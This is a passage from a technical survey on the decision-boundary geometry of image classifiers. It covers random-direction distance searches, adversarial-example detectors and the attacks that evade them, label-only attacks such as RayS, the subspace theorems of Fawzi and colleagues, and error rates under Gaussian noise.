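Every step requires running the network again, so the search is slow. The slowest case, unaltered images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, took about 70 seconds per image on one graphics card. Images close to a boundary took much less time, because the search along each direction stops as soon as the label changes.

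He and colleagues sorted each image's distances from shortest to longest and plotted them as a curve. They compared images by their minimum and median distances. They defined "purity" as the share of directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class, or to the two or three most common combined. If 600 of 1,000 directions lead to "horse", 250 to "dog" and 150 to other classes, the purity is 0.6 for the top class and 0.85 for the top two.

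### Adversarial examples with and without a margin

The study grew out of an attack on region classification, a defence that Cao and Gong proposed in 2017. A region classifier labels many random points in a small cube around the input (100 in these tests) and takes a majority vote. This works well against attacks that stop just past the boundary. To make such examples, He and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. They called these examples OptBrittle. With ordinary networks, region classification correctly labelled 95% of the OptBrittle examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

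Their own attack, OptMargin, pushes 20 points across the boundary together. It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · Σᵢ ℓ(x + r + vᵢ)

where ℓ is positive as long as the network gives a point its correct label, and zero otherwise. Nineteen of the vᵢ are random perpendicular vectors of a fixed length, and the last is zero, so that the adversarial example itself also gets a wrong label. Region classification correctly labelled only 1% of these examples on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

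The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations, converted from RMS. The FGSM examples used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary network | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptBrittle | 2.05 | 2.46 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| OptMargin | 4.42 | 4.70 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| FGSM | 6.13 | 6.19 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

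A margin against random noise added only about 0.07 to the length of the perturbation on CIFAR-10, but it doubled the length on MNIST.

### What surrounds ordinary and adversarial images

Most random directions from an OptBrittle example soon reached a boundary with the original class. Unaltered images had no such boundary, and their labels usually changed much farther away. Purity was also especially high around OptBrittle examples, because so many directions led to the same class. The difference in purity was smaller on CIFAR-10, where unaltered images also tended to have one dominant neighbouring class.

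An attack that stops just past the boundary produces an adversarial example close to it, but this alone would not make the boundary close in most directions. If the boundary were flat, a small random step would recross it at most half the time, because the other half of the directions lead farther into the wrong region. He et al. reported that a small step in nearly every direction crossed back. The boundary must therefore curve around the adversarial example, which explains why a majority vote so often restores the label.

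OptMargin and FGSM examples were farther from decision boundaries, though still closer than unaltered images. On MNIST, no threshold on the minimum or median distance cleanly separated OptMargin examples from unaltered images. The difference was much clearer on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Purity did little to help distinguish either attack's examples from unaltered images.

In random directions, adversarial training moved the boundary closer to unaltered images on MNIST but farther from them on CIFAR-10. He et al. concluded that its effect on robustness to random perturbations is neither always good nor always bad.

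The MNIST result is more surprising, because the nearest boundary seems to have moved farther away. OptBrittle perturbations, which estimate r*, were 20% longer on the adversarially trained network. In Schott and colleagues' tests, described earlier, adversarial training also helped against small ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST. A network can thus become less robust to a typical perturbation even as it becomes more robust to the worst one.

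### Adversarial, between-class and random directions

Before He and colleagues' study, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of direction from the same image. An adversarial direction points to an adversarial example, a between-class direction to the nearest test image of another class, and a random direction to a random point in the input space that the model assigns to another class. Tramèr and colleagues searched along each direction in ℓ2 steps of 0.05, less than a tenth of the step He and colleagues used on MNIST.

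They tested a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. On average, the boundary was closest in adversarial directions, farther in between-class directions and farthest in random ones. For the neural network on MNIST, the average distance in adversarial directions was 1.64. For logistic regression, the between-class distance was about 4.

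The random directions in this comparison share a large common component. For a digit whose pixels are all black or white, and a target whose pixel values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, on average three-quarters of the squared length of the line between them is a shift towards uniform grey, which is the same for every target. The remaining quarter is noise. The distances therefore mostly measure how far an image can fade to grey before its label changes. The directions used by He and colleagues have no such shared component, at least before any correction for the limits on pixel values.

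Tramèr and colleagues mainly wanted to know why adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. They measured the gap |t₁ − t₂| between two models' boundaries, where t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the image to each boundary along the same direction. For most pairs of models, this gap was smaller than the distance to either boundary, in all three kinds of direction. A perturbation that goes somewhat past one model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the other's. The exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions gave much larger gaps.

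Adversarial training of the second network widened the average gap in adversarial directions from 0.32 to 0.63. In an average case, a perturbation of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would still cross both boundaries, and the attack used perturbations of length 5. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary and had mainly damaged the gradients that attacks rely on. The CIFAR-10 results of He and colleagues don't fit this explanation, since adversarial training with PGD made OptBrittle perturbations more than four times as long.

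Searching in random directions is a poor way to find the nearest boundary, so *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) uses DeepFool to estimate r* instead. This attack treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes.

### Detecting adversarial examples from their surroundings

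Since no single threshold worked on MNIST, He and colleagues trained a small neural network as a detector. Its input was the sorted list of distances and the purity of the top one, two and three classes. They used 8,000 pairs of unaltered and adversarial MNIST images for training and another 2,000 for testing, but for CIFAR-10 they had only 350 training pairs and 100 test pairs. The table shows the percentage of unaltered images the detector wrongly flagged and the percentage of adversarial examples it missed.

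| Classifier | Attack used to train the detector | Unaltered images flagged | OptBrittle missed | OptMargin missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | OptBrittle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 74.1 |
| MNIST, ordinary | OptMargin | 9.6 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OptBrittle | 2.6 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 10.3 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | OptBrittle | 5.3 | 3.2 | 56.8 |
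| CIFAR-10, ordinary | OptMargin | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptBrittle | 0.0 | 2.4 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 3.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

He and colleagues scored each detector by its accuracy on the least favourable mix of unaltered and adversarial images. The best detector for MNIST scored 90.4%, because it wrongly flagged 9.6% of unaltered images. The best one for CIFAR-10 scored 96.4%, but there were only about 100 test pairs, so a single image changes that score by roughly one percentage point.

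A detector trained only on OptBrittle examples missed between 40% and 74% of OptMargin examples, so a modest change to the attack was often enough to evade it. A detector trained on OptMargin examples generalised much better to OptBrittle examples.

FGSM examples were harder to detect, even for detectors trained on them. On ordinary networks, the detector missed 12.8% of them on MNIST and 32.9% on CIFAR-10, while wrongly flagging 7.0% and 20.0% of unaltered images. In a small test on ImageNet, it missed 41% and wrongly flagged 39%, not much better than guessing. FGSM perturbations are much longer than the other two kinds and leave the image farther from any boundary, so its surroundings look more like those of an unaltered image. He and colleagues left open whether attackers who knew about the detector could make the resemblance even closer.

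Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that uses random noise without searching for the boundary. Let y be the label that the network gives to x, and let z be any other class. The test measures how much random noise η shifts the scores from y towards z, on average:

Δ_z = E[ (g_z(x + η) − g_y(x + η)) − (g_z(x) − g_y(x)) ]

It then standardises Δ_z, using the mean and standard deviation of the same shift in natural training images, and flags x if the result exceeds a threshold for any z. Roth and colleagues chose thresholds that would wrongly flag about 1% of natural images. The idea is that noise partly undoes an adversarial perturbation, so the scores move back towards the original class.

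On three CIFAR-10 networks, the test caught between 93.8% and 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of natural images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% and wrongly flagged at most 1.9%. The class whose score most exceeds its threshold also indicates the original label. With an additional classifier trained on these scores, the best CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 92.7% of the PGD examples.

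Roth and colleagues estimated r* with DeepFool and found that these PGD examples were farther from a boundary on average than natural images were (0.37 compared with 0.27). PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and on average the boundary lay 43% of the way from the natural image to the adversarial one. Noise made the original class more probable but generally did not make it the most probable class again, whereas a small random step usually restores the label of an OptBrittle example.

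The region still has the same general shape in both studies. When Roth and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over many random directions, the adversarial example lay in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and averages the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, much as OptMargin uses 20 shifted copies. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, and the test wrongly flagged up to 4.5% of natural images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) and *GraphRectify* (2026) both report that detectors that seem reliable against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks designed to evade them.

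Tramèr gave a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose a detector correctly labels x and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. One can then build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of the rejected one and returns its label. Such an input always exists, because x itself is one. Every such input is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is correct.

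The search for an accepted input can be impractically slow, but it needs no extra training data. A detector with very high claimed robustness therefore implies a classifier far better than any known. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied such a classifier. The test by Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions. Its results with detection at ε = 8/255 imply at least 66% robust accuracy, while the best classifier in the comparison reached 79% at ε = 4/255. The claim is plausible by this standard, but the test might still fail against a stronger attack.

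### What distorts the distances

He and colleagues' step size is coarse for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 length of 0.43, more than twice the average OptBrittle perturbation on the ordinary network (0.18). The recorded distance can exceed the true one by up to a full step. This error matters little for an unaltered image whose boundary is many steps away, but it can hide most of the detail around an adversarial example.

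The search can also skip boundaries if the label changes and changes back between two checked points. It then records a later boundary, perhaps with a different class. Halving the step size makes this less likely but doubles the number of times the network must run.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) instead used a binary search in small subspaces chosen for their close boundaries. The search starts from two points with different labels and repeatedly halves the interval between them. This locates one boundary crossing precisely in few steps, but can miss others closer to the image.

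A subtler problem is that clipping pixels to their valid range changes the direction of a random step. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a random step pushes about half of them out of range. Paiton and colleagues report that He and colleagues clipped these values back into range before running the network. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped directions were still perpendicular, and most of the angles between them were well below 90°.

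In an image with only black and white pixels, clipping cancels about half of the changes, and all the remaining ones move pixels towards grey. Two perpendicular random directions then end up about 71° apart (a cosine of about 1/π). A direction and its opposite end up 90° apart instead of 180°, because they change different pixels. The 1,568 searches on MNIST therefore did not cover the input space evenly. Clipping also shortens each step by about 30%, so a distance measured before clipping is too long.

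Ignoring the limits would avoid these errors, but many of the boundary points found would then not be valid images. Paiton and colleagues discarded the directions that led to such points. In their subspaces, this left at least 40% of directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10% in one case on MNIST. Discarding directions also biases the remaining distances towards close boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues searched towards other valid images, which avoids this problem until the search reaches the target image, because a straight line between two valid images never leaves the valid range.

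The choice of norm affects comparisons between kinds of perturbation. An FGSM perturbation has the same size in RMS and in ℓ∞, but the largest entry of a random perturbation on CIFAR-10 is typically three to four times its RMS size. The ratio of the boundary distance in a random direction to the distance in the FGSM direction is therefore three to four times larger in ℓ∞ than in RMS. Dividing by √d also hides differences in ℓ2 length between datasets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an RMS change of 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of 2.8 on MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

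Finally, searching more directions can lower the minimum but never raise it. Even with 1,000 directions, it usually remains far above r*, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary.

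## How random-direction distances relate to the nearest boundary

If the decision boundary near an input is flat, a short calculation shows how much a random search overstates r*, the distance to the nearest boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the general relation, extended it to gently curved boundaries and tested it on trained networks.

### One line through the input

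Let n be the unit vector that points from the input x to the nearest point of a flat boundary, and let u be a random unit vector. A step of length t along u moves the input t · (u · n) towards the boundary. If one searches both ways along the line, the directional distance is therefore

t = r* / |u · n|

The cosine u · n follows almost exactly a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, so t is of order √d · r*. The median of |u · n| is 0.67/√d. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, the median distance along a random line is therefore about 82r*.

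The distance to the boundary varies widely from line to line. About 5% of lines reach it within 28r*, and another 5% travel more than 880r* before reaching it. Some lines run so nearly parallel to the boundary that the average distance is infinite, which makes the median the better summary.

The shortest perturbations that He and colleagues found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.18 in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation 82 times as long has a norm of about 15 and changes a typical colour value by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is heavy, obvious noise.

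### Searching a whole subspace

Fawzi and colleagues call the shortest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace "semi-random" noise, because the subspace is random but the perturbation within it is the worst possible.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose scores at x differ by c, and let w be the gradient of that difference. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is parallel to w and has length

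r* = |c| / ‖w‖₂

Inside a subspace S, only the projection of w onto S, written Pw, affects the scores. The shortest perturbation in S is parallel to Pw and has length |c| / ‖Pw‖₂. Dividing one by the other gives

(distance within S) / r* = ‖w‖₂ / ‖Pw‖₂

Projecting a fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto the first m coordinate axes. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector average 1/d each, so m of them add up to m/d on average. The nearest boundary within the subspace is therefore at a distance of about

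√(d/m) · r*

The formula √(d/m) · r* estimates the distance to the decision boundary within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, where r* is the distance to the nearest boundary point. It gives √d · r* for a single direction and r* for the whole input space. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a single pair of classes and m of at least 250, the distance in a random subspace is within about 13% of √(d/m) · r* with 90% probability, whatever the value of d.

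Because the distance grows only with the square root of d/m, an attacker who searches just 1% of the dimensions finds an error at about 10r*, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by restricting a perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, a subspace with d/m = 228. They found a combination that changed an ImageNet network's label without visibly changing the image. The formula would give a perturbation of about 15r* for this subspace, although its directions were not random.

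### The limits of blind sampling

The table compares searches for a flat boundary between two classes in 3,072 dimensions, using calculated rather than measured figures. "Best of" a number of random directions means the shortest distance to the boundary when each direction is searched one way only. The subspace rows assume that the search finds the nearest boundary point within the subspace.

| Search | Typical distance found |
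|---|---|
| One random line, searched both ways | 82r* |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 17r* |
| Best of 1,000,000 random directions | 11.5r* |
| Random subspace of 31 dimensions (1%) | 10r* |
| Random subspace of 307 dimensions (10%) | 3.2r* |
| Whole input space | r* |

A thousand times as many random directions lower the result only from 17r* to 11.5r*. To come within a factor of two of r*, at least one direction must have a cosine of 1/2 or more with n, which means an angle of at most 60°. A bound that Fawzi and colleagues use in their proof limits the probability of this for a single random line:

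P(|u · n| ≥ 1/2) ≤ √(d/4) · (1 − (d/4 − 1)/(d − 1))^((d−1)/2)

For d = 3,072, the right-hand side is about e⁻⁴³⁸. Random sampling would therefore take roughly e⁴⁴⁰ directions, a number with nearly 200 digits.

The smallest distance found in a random search is only an upper bound on r*, so it cannot certify robustness, and the bound is usually loose. If the boundary were flat, dividing the smallest of 1,000 distances by 17 would give a rough estimate of r*, but the search cannot confirm that the boundary is flat.

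Taking the minimum also wastes most of the measurements. Suppose one measures the distances t₁ to t_d along d perpendicular lines that span the input space. The squared cosines between n and these lines add up to 1, and each cosine has size r*/tᵢ, so for a single flat boundary

1/r*² = 1/t₁² + 1/t₂² + … + 1/t_d²

Together, the distances determine r* exactly, even when the shortest of them is many times longer than r*. This calculation fails if the boundary curves, if different lines reach boundaries with different classes, or if clipping pixel values changes the angles between the lines.

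### Curved boundaries

To extend the relation to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At a point p on the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches p and lies entirely in one class's region. Do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. Let q be the smallest such radius over the whole boundary between the two classes. The curvature is then

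κ = 1/q

A flat boundary has room for arbitrarily large balls, so κ = 0. If the boundary consists of spheres of radius R that are far apart, κ = 1/R. The definition also counts narrow gaps as curvature. If one class occupies the space between two parallel planes a distance 2a apart, a ball inside it has radius at most a, so κ is at least 1/a although both planes are flat.

Their second theorem covers a boundary between two classes that satisfies

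κ · r* ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where r* is the distance to that boundary and ζ depends on m and on how often the result may fail. For large m, ζ is close to 1. Under this condition, the distance within a random subspace is again about √(d/m) · r*. The curvature lowers the bounds for a flat boundary by at most 12.5% or raises them by at most 45%. For several classes, the condition applies only to pairs whose boundaries are reasonably close to x. It ignores the sharp corners where boundaries between different pairs meet.

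The condition is strictest for single directions. The next table gives the smallest ball radius that meets the condition for d = 3,072 when the theorem must hold with at least 80% probability.

| Subspace dimension, m | Predicted distance, √(d/m) · r* | Smallest allowed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5r* | 79r* |
| 31 | 10r* | 1,200r* |
| 1 | 55r* | 17 million r* |

A search in fewer dimensions travels farther sideways before it reaches the boundary. At a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). With s = √(d/m) · r*, this bend is small compared with r* only if r*/R is small compared with m/d. This is the theorem's condition, apart from the constants.

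The figure of 17 million is so high partly because the theorem must also cover lines almost parallel to the boundary. But much larger curvatures also affect typical lines. Suppose the wrongly labelled region is a ball of radius 1,000r* whose surface is r* from the input. Only 1.3% of random lines through the input would hit it. If instead the correctly labelled region is a ball of that radius, with the input r* inside its surface, the median distance is 34r*, compared with 82r* for a flat boundary. A boundary that looks almost flat at the scale of r* can therefore make random directions much safer or much less safe than the flat formula predicts.

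### The test on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they chose a random subspace and estimated the distance to the nearest boundary within that subspace and in the whole input space. They then divided the subspace distance by √(d/m) times the whole-space distance, so a ratio of 1 means the formula is exact. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this ratio for three of the five subspace sizes they tested below the full dimension.

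| Network and dataset | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Every average was between 1.00 and 1.10, so the formula predicts the average distance well. It is less accurate for individual images. At m/d = 1/100, a flat boundary between two classes would give a standard deviation of about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The measured standard deviations are larger, by a factor of three to four on ImageNet. Curvature or an imperfect search could cause this.

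Both distances in each ratio came from a method similar to DeepFool, which finds upper bounds. If the search overstated both by the same factor, the error would cancel out in the ratio. The smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the experiments did not test single directions, where the theorem's condition is hardest to meet.

Fawzi and colleagues inferred from the close fit that the boundaries have little curvature. They checked this by drawing two-dimensional slices rather than calculating κ, which is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Each slice passed through an image and was spanned by the image's shortest known perturbation and one random direction. In these slices the boundary was nearly straight except where boundaries with different classes met, and its curvature was low enough to satisfy the theorem's condition for m as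 small as a thousandth of d. But κ depends on the point where the whole boundary curves most, and random slices can easily miss a few directions in which the boundary bends sharply. Later studies measured the curvature in separate directions.

### Noise in other norms

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to noise drawn evenly from an ℓp ball. They asked how large the ball must be for a given small share of the noise to change the label. For a linear classifier with gradient w, its radius divided by the nearest boundary distance in the same norm is of order

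d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1

For p = 2 the ratio is again √d. In other norms it depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. With ℓ∞ noise, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is about 0.8√d if w points in a random direction. But if the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio is 1, and random noise is nearly as harmful as an attack. With ℓ1 noise and a random w, the ratio is about √(2d · log d), larger than in the ℓ2 norm, because an ℓ1 attacker can put the whole perturbation on the most influential pixel.

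The same result holds for a deep network if the boundary stays between two parallel planes close to its tangent plane at the closest point. The boundary must stay between them as far out as the noise reaches, which can be hundreds of times r*.

Franceschi and colleagues tested their estimate on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images, using noise strong enough to change 1.5% of labels. They took the one free constant, 0.72, from a linear classifier trained on MNIST, yet the estimate closely matched the measured noise levels for every p they tried. This supports the √d rule for single random directions, which the subspace test had not covered. However, the noise level that changes 1.5% of labels reflects the most harmful directions rather than the median one.

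The formula from Franceschi and colleagues also predicts how coarsely one can round an image's colours without changing its label, since rounding acts much like ℓ∞ noise. In a test on 8,000 images, most kept their labels even when encoded with very few bits, such as 3, despite obvious distortion. The formula worked less well for noise added only to nearly white pixels. When an image had many of them, the network sometimes tolerated more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggested that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise is not random relative to the boundary.

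### Directions towards other images

An attack can find much better directions without using the network's gradients. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried directions toward other data points. For each MNIST test image, their attack projects every other test image onto the ball of radius ε around it and runs the network on each projected point. If the label changes, that point is an adversarial example.

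With ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, this reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 90.6%. The best gradient-based attack they knew of reduced it to 88.79%. Using existing images with no optimisation therefore produced nearly as many errors as the best attack, because the data contain information about where the boundaries are that random directions lack.

### Searching with labels alone

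Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, improve a direction step by step, using only the network's predicted labels. They consider directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, because earlier work had found most PGD perturbations there. The search works as follows:

1. Start with +1 in every entry.
2. Reverse the signs in one block of the image.
3. Check the label along the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction.
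4. Otherwise, find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval, and keep the new direction if the distance is shorter.
5. After trying every block, divide the image into blocks half the size and repeat.

Step 3 rejects a bad direction with a single query, but it can also reject a good one if the label changes and then changes back before the point checked. Large blocks save queries because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction. With enough queries, the blocks shrink to single entries, and the search ends at a local minimum, where no single sign change would shorten the distance.

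With a limit of 10,000 queries, RayS found adversarial examples within ε = 0.05 for 99.8% of images on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a median of 296 queries. Three earlier label-only methods succeeded on 14% to 36% of images under the same limit, though they were designed mainly for the ℓ2 norm.

Chen and Gu also measured the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary for five defended CIFAR-10 networks, using up to 40,000 queries per image. SignOPT and HSJA are earlier label-only methods. The last two columns give percentage accuracy at ε = 0.031 under 100-step PGD and under RayS.

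| Training method | Distance, SignOPT | Distance, HSJA | Distance, RayS | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 60.1 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.169 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 75.3 | 46.9 |

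For the same network, the largest distance estimate is about five to six times the smallest, and only the smallest is very informative about r*. The last three networks look the most robust under PGD, but RayS finds closer boundaries around their images than around those of the first two. A search that doesn't use gradients can therefore expose defences that only make gradients misleading.

### Estimating the boundary's normal from labels

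Another kind of label-only attack first finds any point on the boundary and then samples around it. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with small random changes to the input of an image generator. It multiplies each change by +1 if the resulting image is adversarial and by −1 if it isn't, then averages the results. The components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel, so the average points roughly along the normal.

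For a flat boundary, the average over N labeled samples in m dimensions has a component of about 0.8 along the normal and an error of about √(m/N) in the other directions. With 1,000 labels in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between the average and the normal is therefore about 0.41. Moving from the original image along the average reaches the boundary at 2.4r*, compared with 17r* for the best of 1,000 random directions. With 3,072 labels, the distance along the average falls to 1.6r*.

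Near the boundary, the label after a random step shows which side the step landed on, and the number of samples needed to estimate the boundary's normal grows in proportion to the dimension, not exponentially. Far from the boundary, nearly all small steps leave the label unchanged and give no information about the normal. On a curved boundary, the normal at a distant point may differ from the normal at the nearest point, so a search has to move closer and estimate it again. Sampling through a generator also reduces m, but it limits the search to changes the generator can produce.

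### Closest flip points

With full access to the network, one can look for the nearest boundary point directly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, call a point on the decision boundary a "flip point". For an image x and another class j, they look for

min ‖z − x‖₂ such that the predicted class and class j have equal scores at z, and no other class scores higher

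The search starts at x. The problem is not convex, so no solver is guaranteed to find the global minimum. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several solvers, which almost always ended at the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one type of solver found a closer point than the others. This agreement is reassuring, but the distance found is still only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

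Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 coefficients that summarise each image instead of its pixels. For one image, the closest flip point on the decision boundary was 0.178 away. Minimising the loss for the wrong label within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 gave an adversarial example at 0.494. The two directions were 12.7° apart, which would lengthen the distance to a flat boundary by 2.5%, so nearly all of the difference came from going past the boundary. The line to the adversarial example did cross the boundary much earlier. A researcher who uses a fixed-ε attack to estimate r* should therefore at least search back along the attack's perturbation for the first change of label.

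They also tested a common shortcut, estimating the distance by dividing the gap between the scores by the length of that gap's gradient. This underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by 20 or more for some farther away. Following the gradient's direction until the label changed worked better, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of images, however, the line left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary.

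Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that the boundaries were highly curved. If they were flat, a straight line between two flip points would stay on the boundary, but the scores along such lines rose and fell. The nearly straight slices that Fawzi and colleagues drew may not contradict this, because they came from different networks and covered a different scale. Flip points of separate images can be very far apart compared with r*, and a boundary can be nearly flat around each one yet bend a great deal between them. The average of 1.06 suggests that the function is fairly simple between most images and their nearest boundary.

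### Current minimum-distance estimates

Researchers still choose between bounds that are quick to compute and bounds that are tight. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method to compute many upper bounds on boundary distance quickly. Paiton and colleagues built subspaces from directions with close boundaries and found that the distance to the boundary still rose with each dimension they added, most steeply over the first few.

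The most thorough recent estimates combine several attacks that each search for the shortest perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a pool of such attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. One of the attacks is a version of PGD that shrinks ε towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far when it succeeds, and enlarges ε when it fails. Random restarts and targeting different wrong labels reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

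Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so the evaluation uses selected combinations of attacks that need 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. The combinations were chosen using 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tested on 13 others, where their curves of accuracy against ε were compared with AutoAttack's. At 12,000 passes, the combinations came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks.

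The distances also showed that a defence's rank can depend heavily on the chosen ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

The best known curve is only the best this pool of attacks can achieve, so a combination that comes within 1% of it may still be far from the true r*.

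## Estimating boundary distance from error rates under random noise

One can add noise of a fixed strength to an image many times and count the classifier's errors, instead of measuring how far one can move in each random direction before the label changes. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate determines r*, the distance to the nearest boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this relation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to ask whether adversarial examples are closer to images than one should expect.

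### The half-space model

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r* from an image, and the network mislabels everything beyond it. That region is a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension d. The network errs when this component exceeds r*, so the share of noisy copies it gets wrong is

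μ = 1 − Φ(r*/σ), which gives r* = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

If noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of 1%, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. In d dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√d. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 it is about 5.5, or 24 times that distance. A 1% error rate under clearly visible noise therefore implies that there is a misclassified image much too close to the original for a person to see the difference.

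Reducing the error rate moves the boundary back only slowly. These are the distances for σ = 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

Even with very strong noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

### How well the predictions matched

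Ford and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. When they grouped the images in fifties and took medians, most distances were close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

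They also drew two-dimensional slices through single images. Each slice contained an error found with noise and another found with PGD. In both slices below, the two errors lay in one connected region whose edge looked nearly straight.

| Image | σ | Noisy copies given the wrong label shown | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
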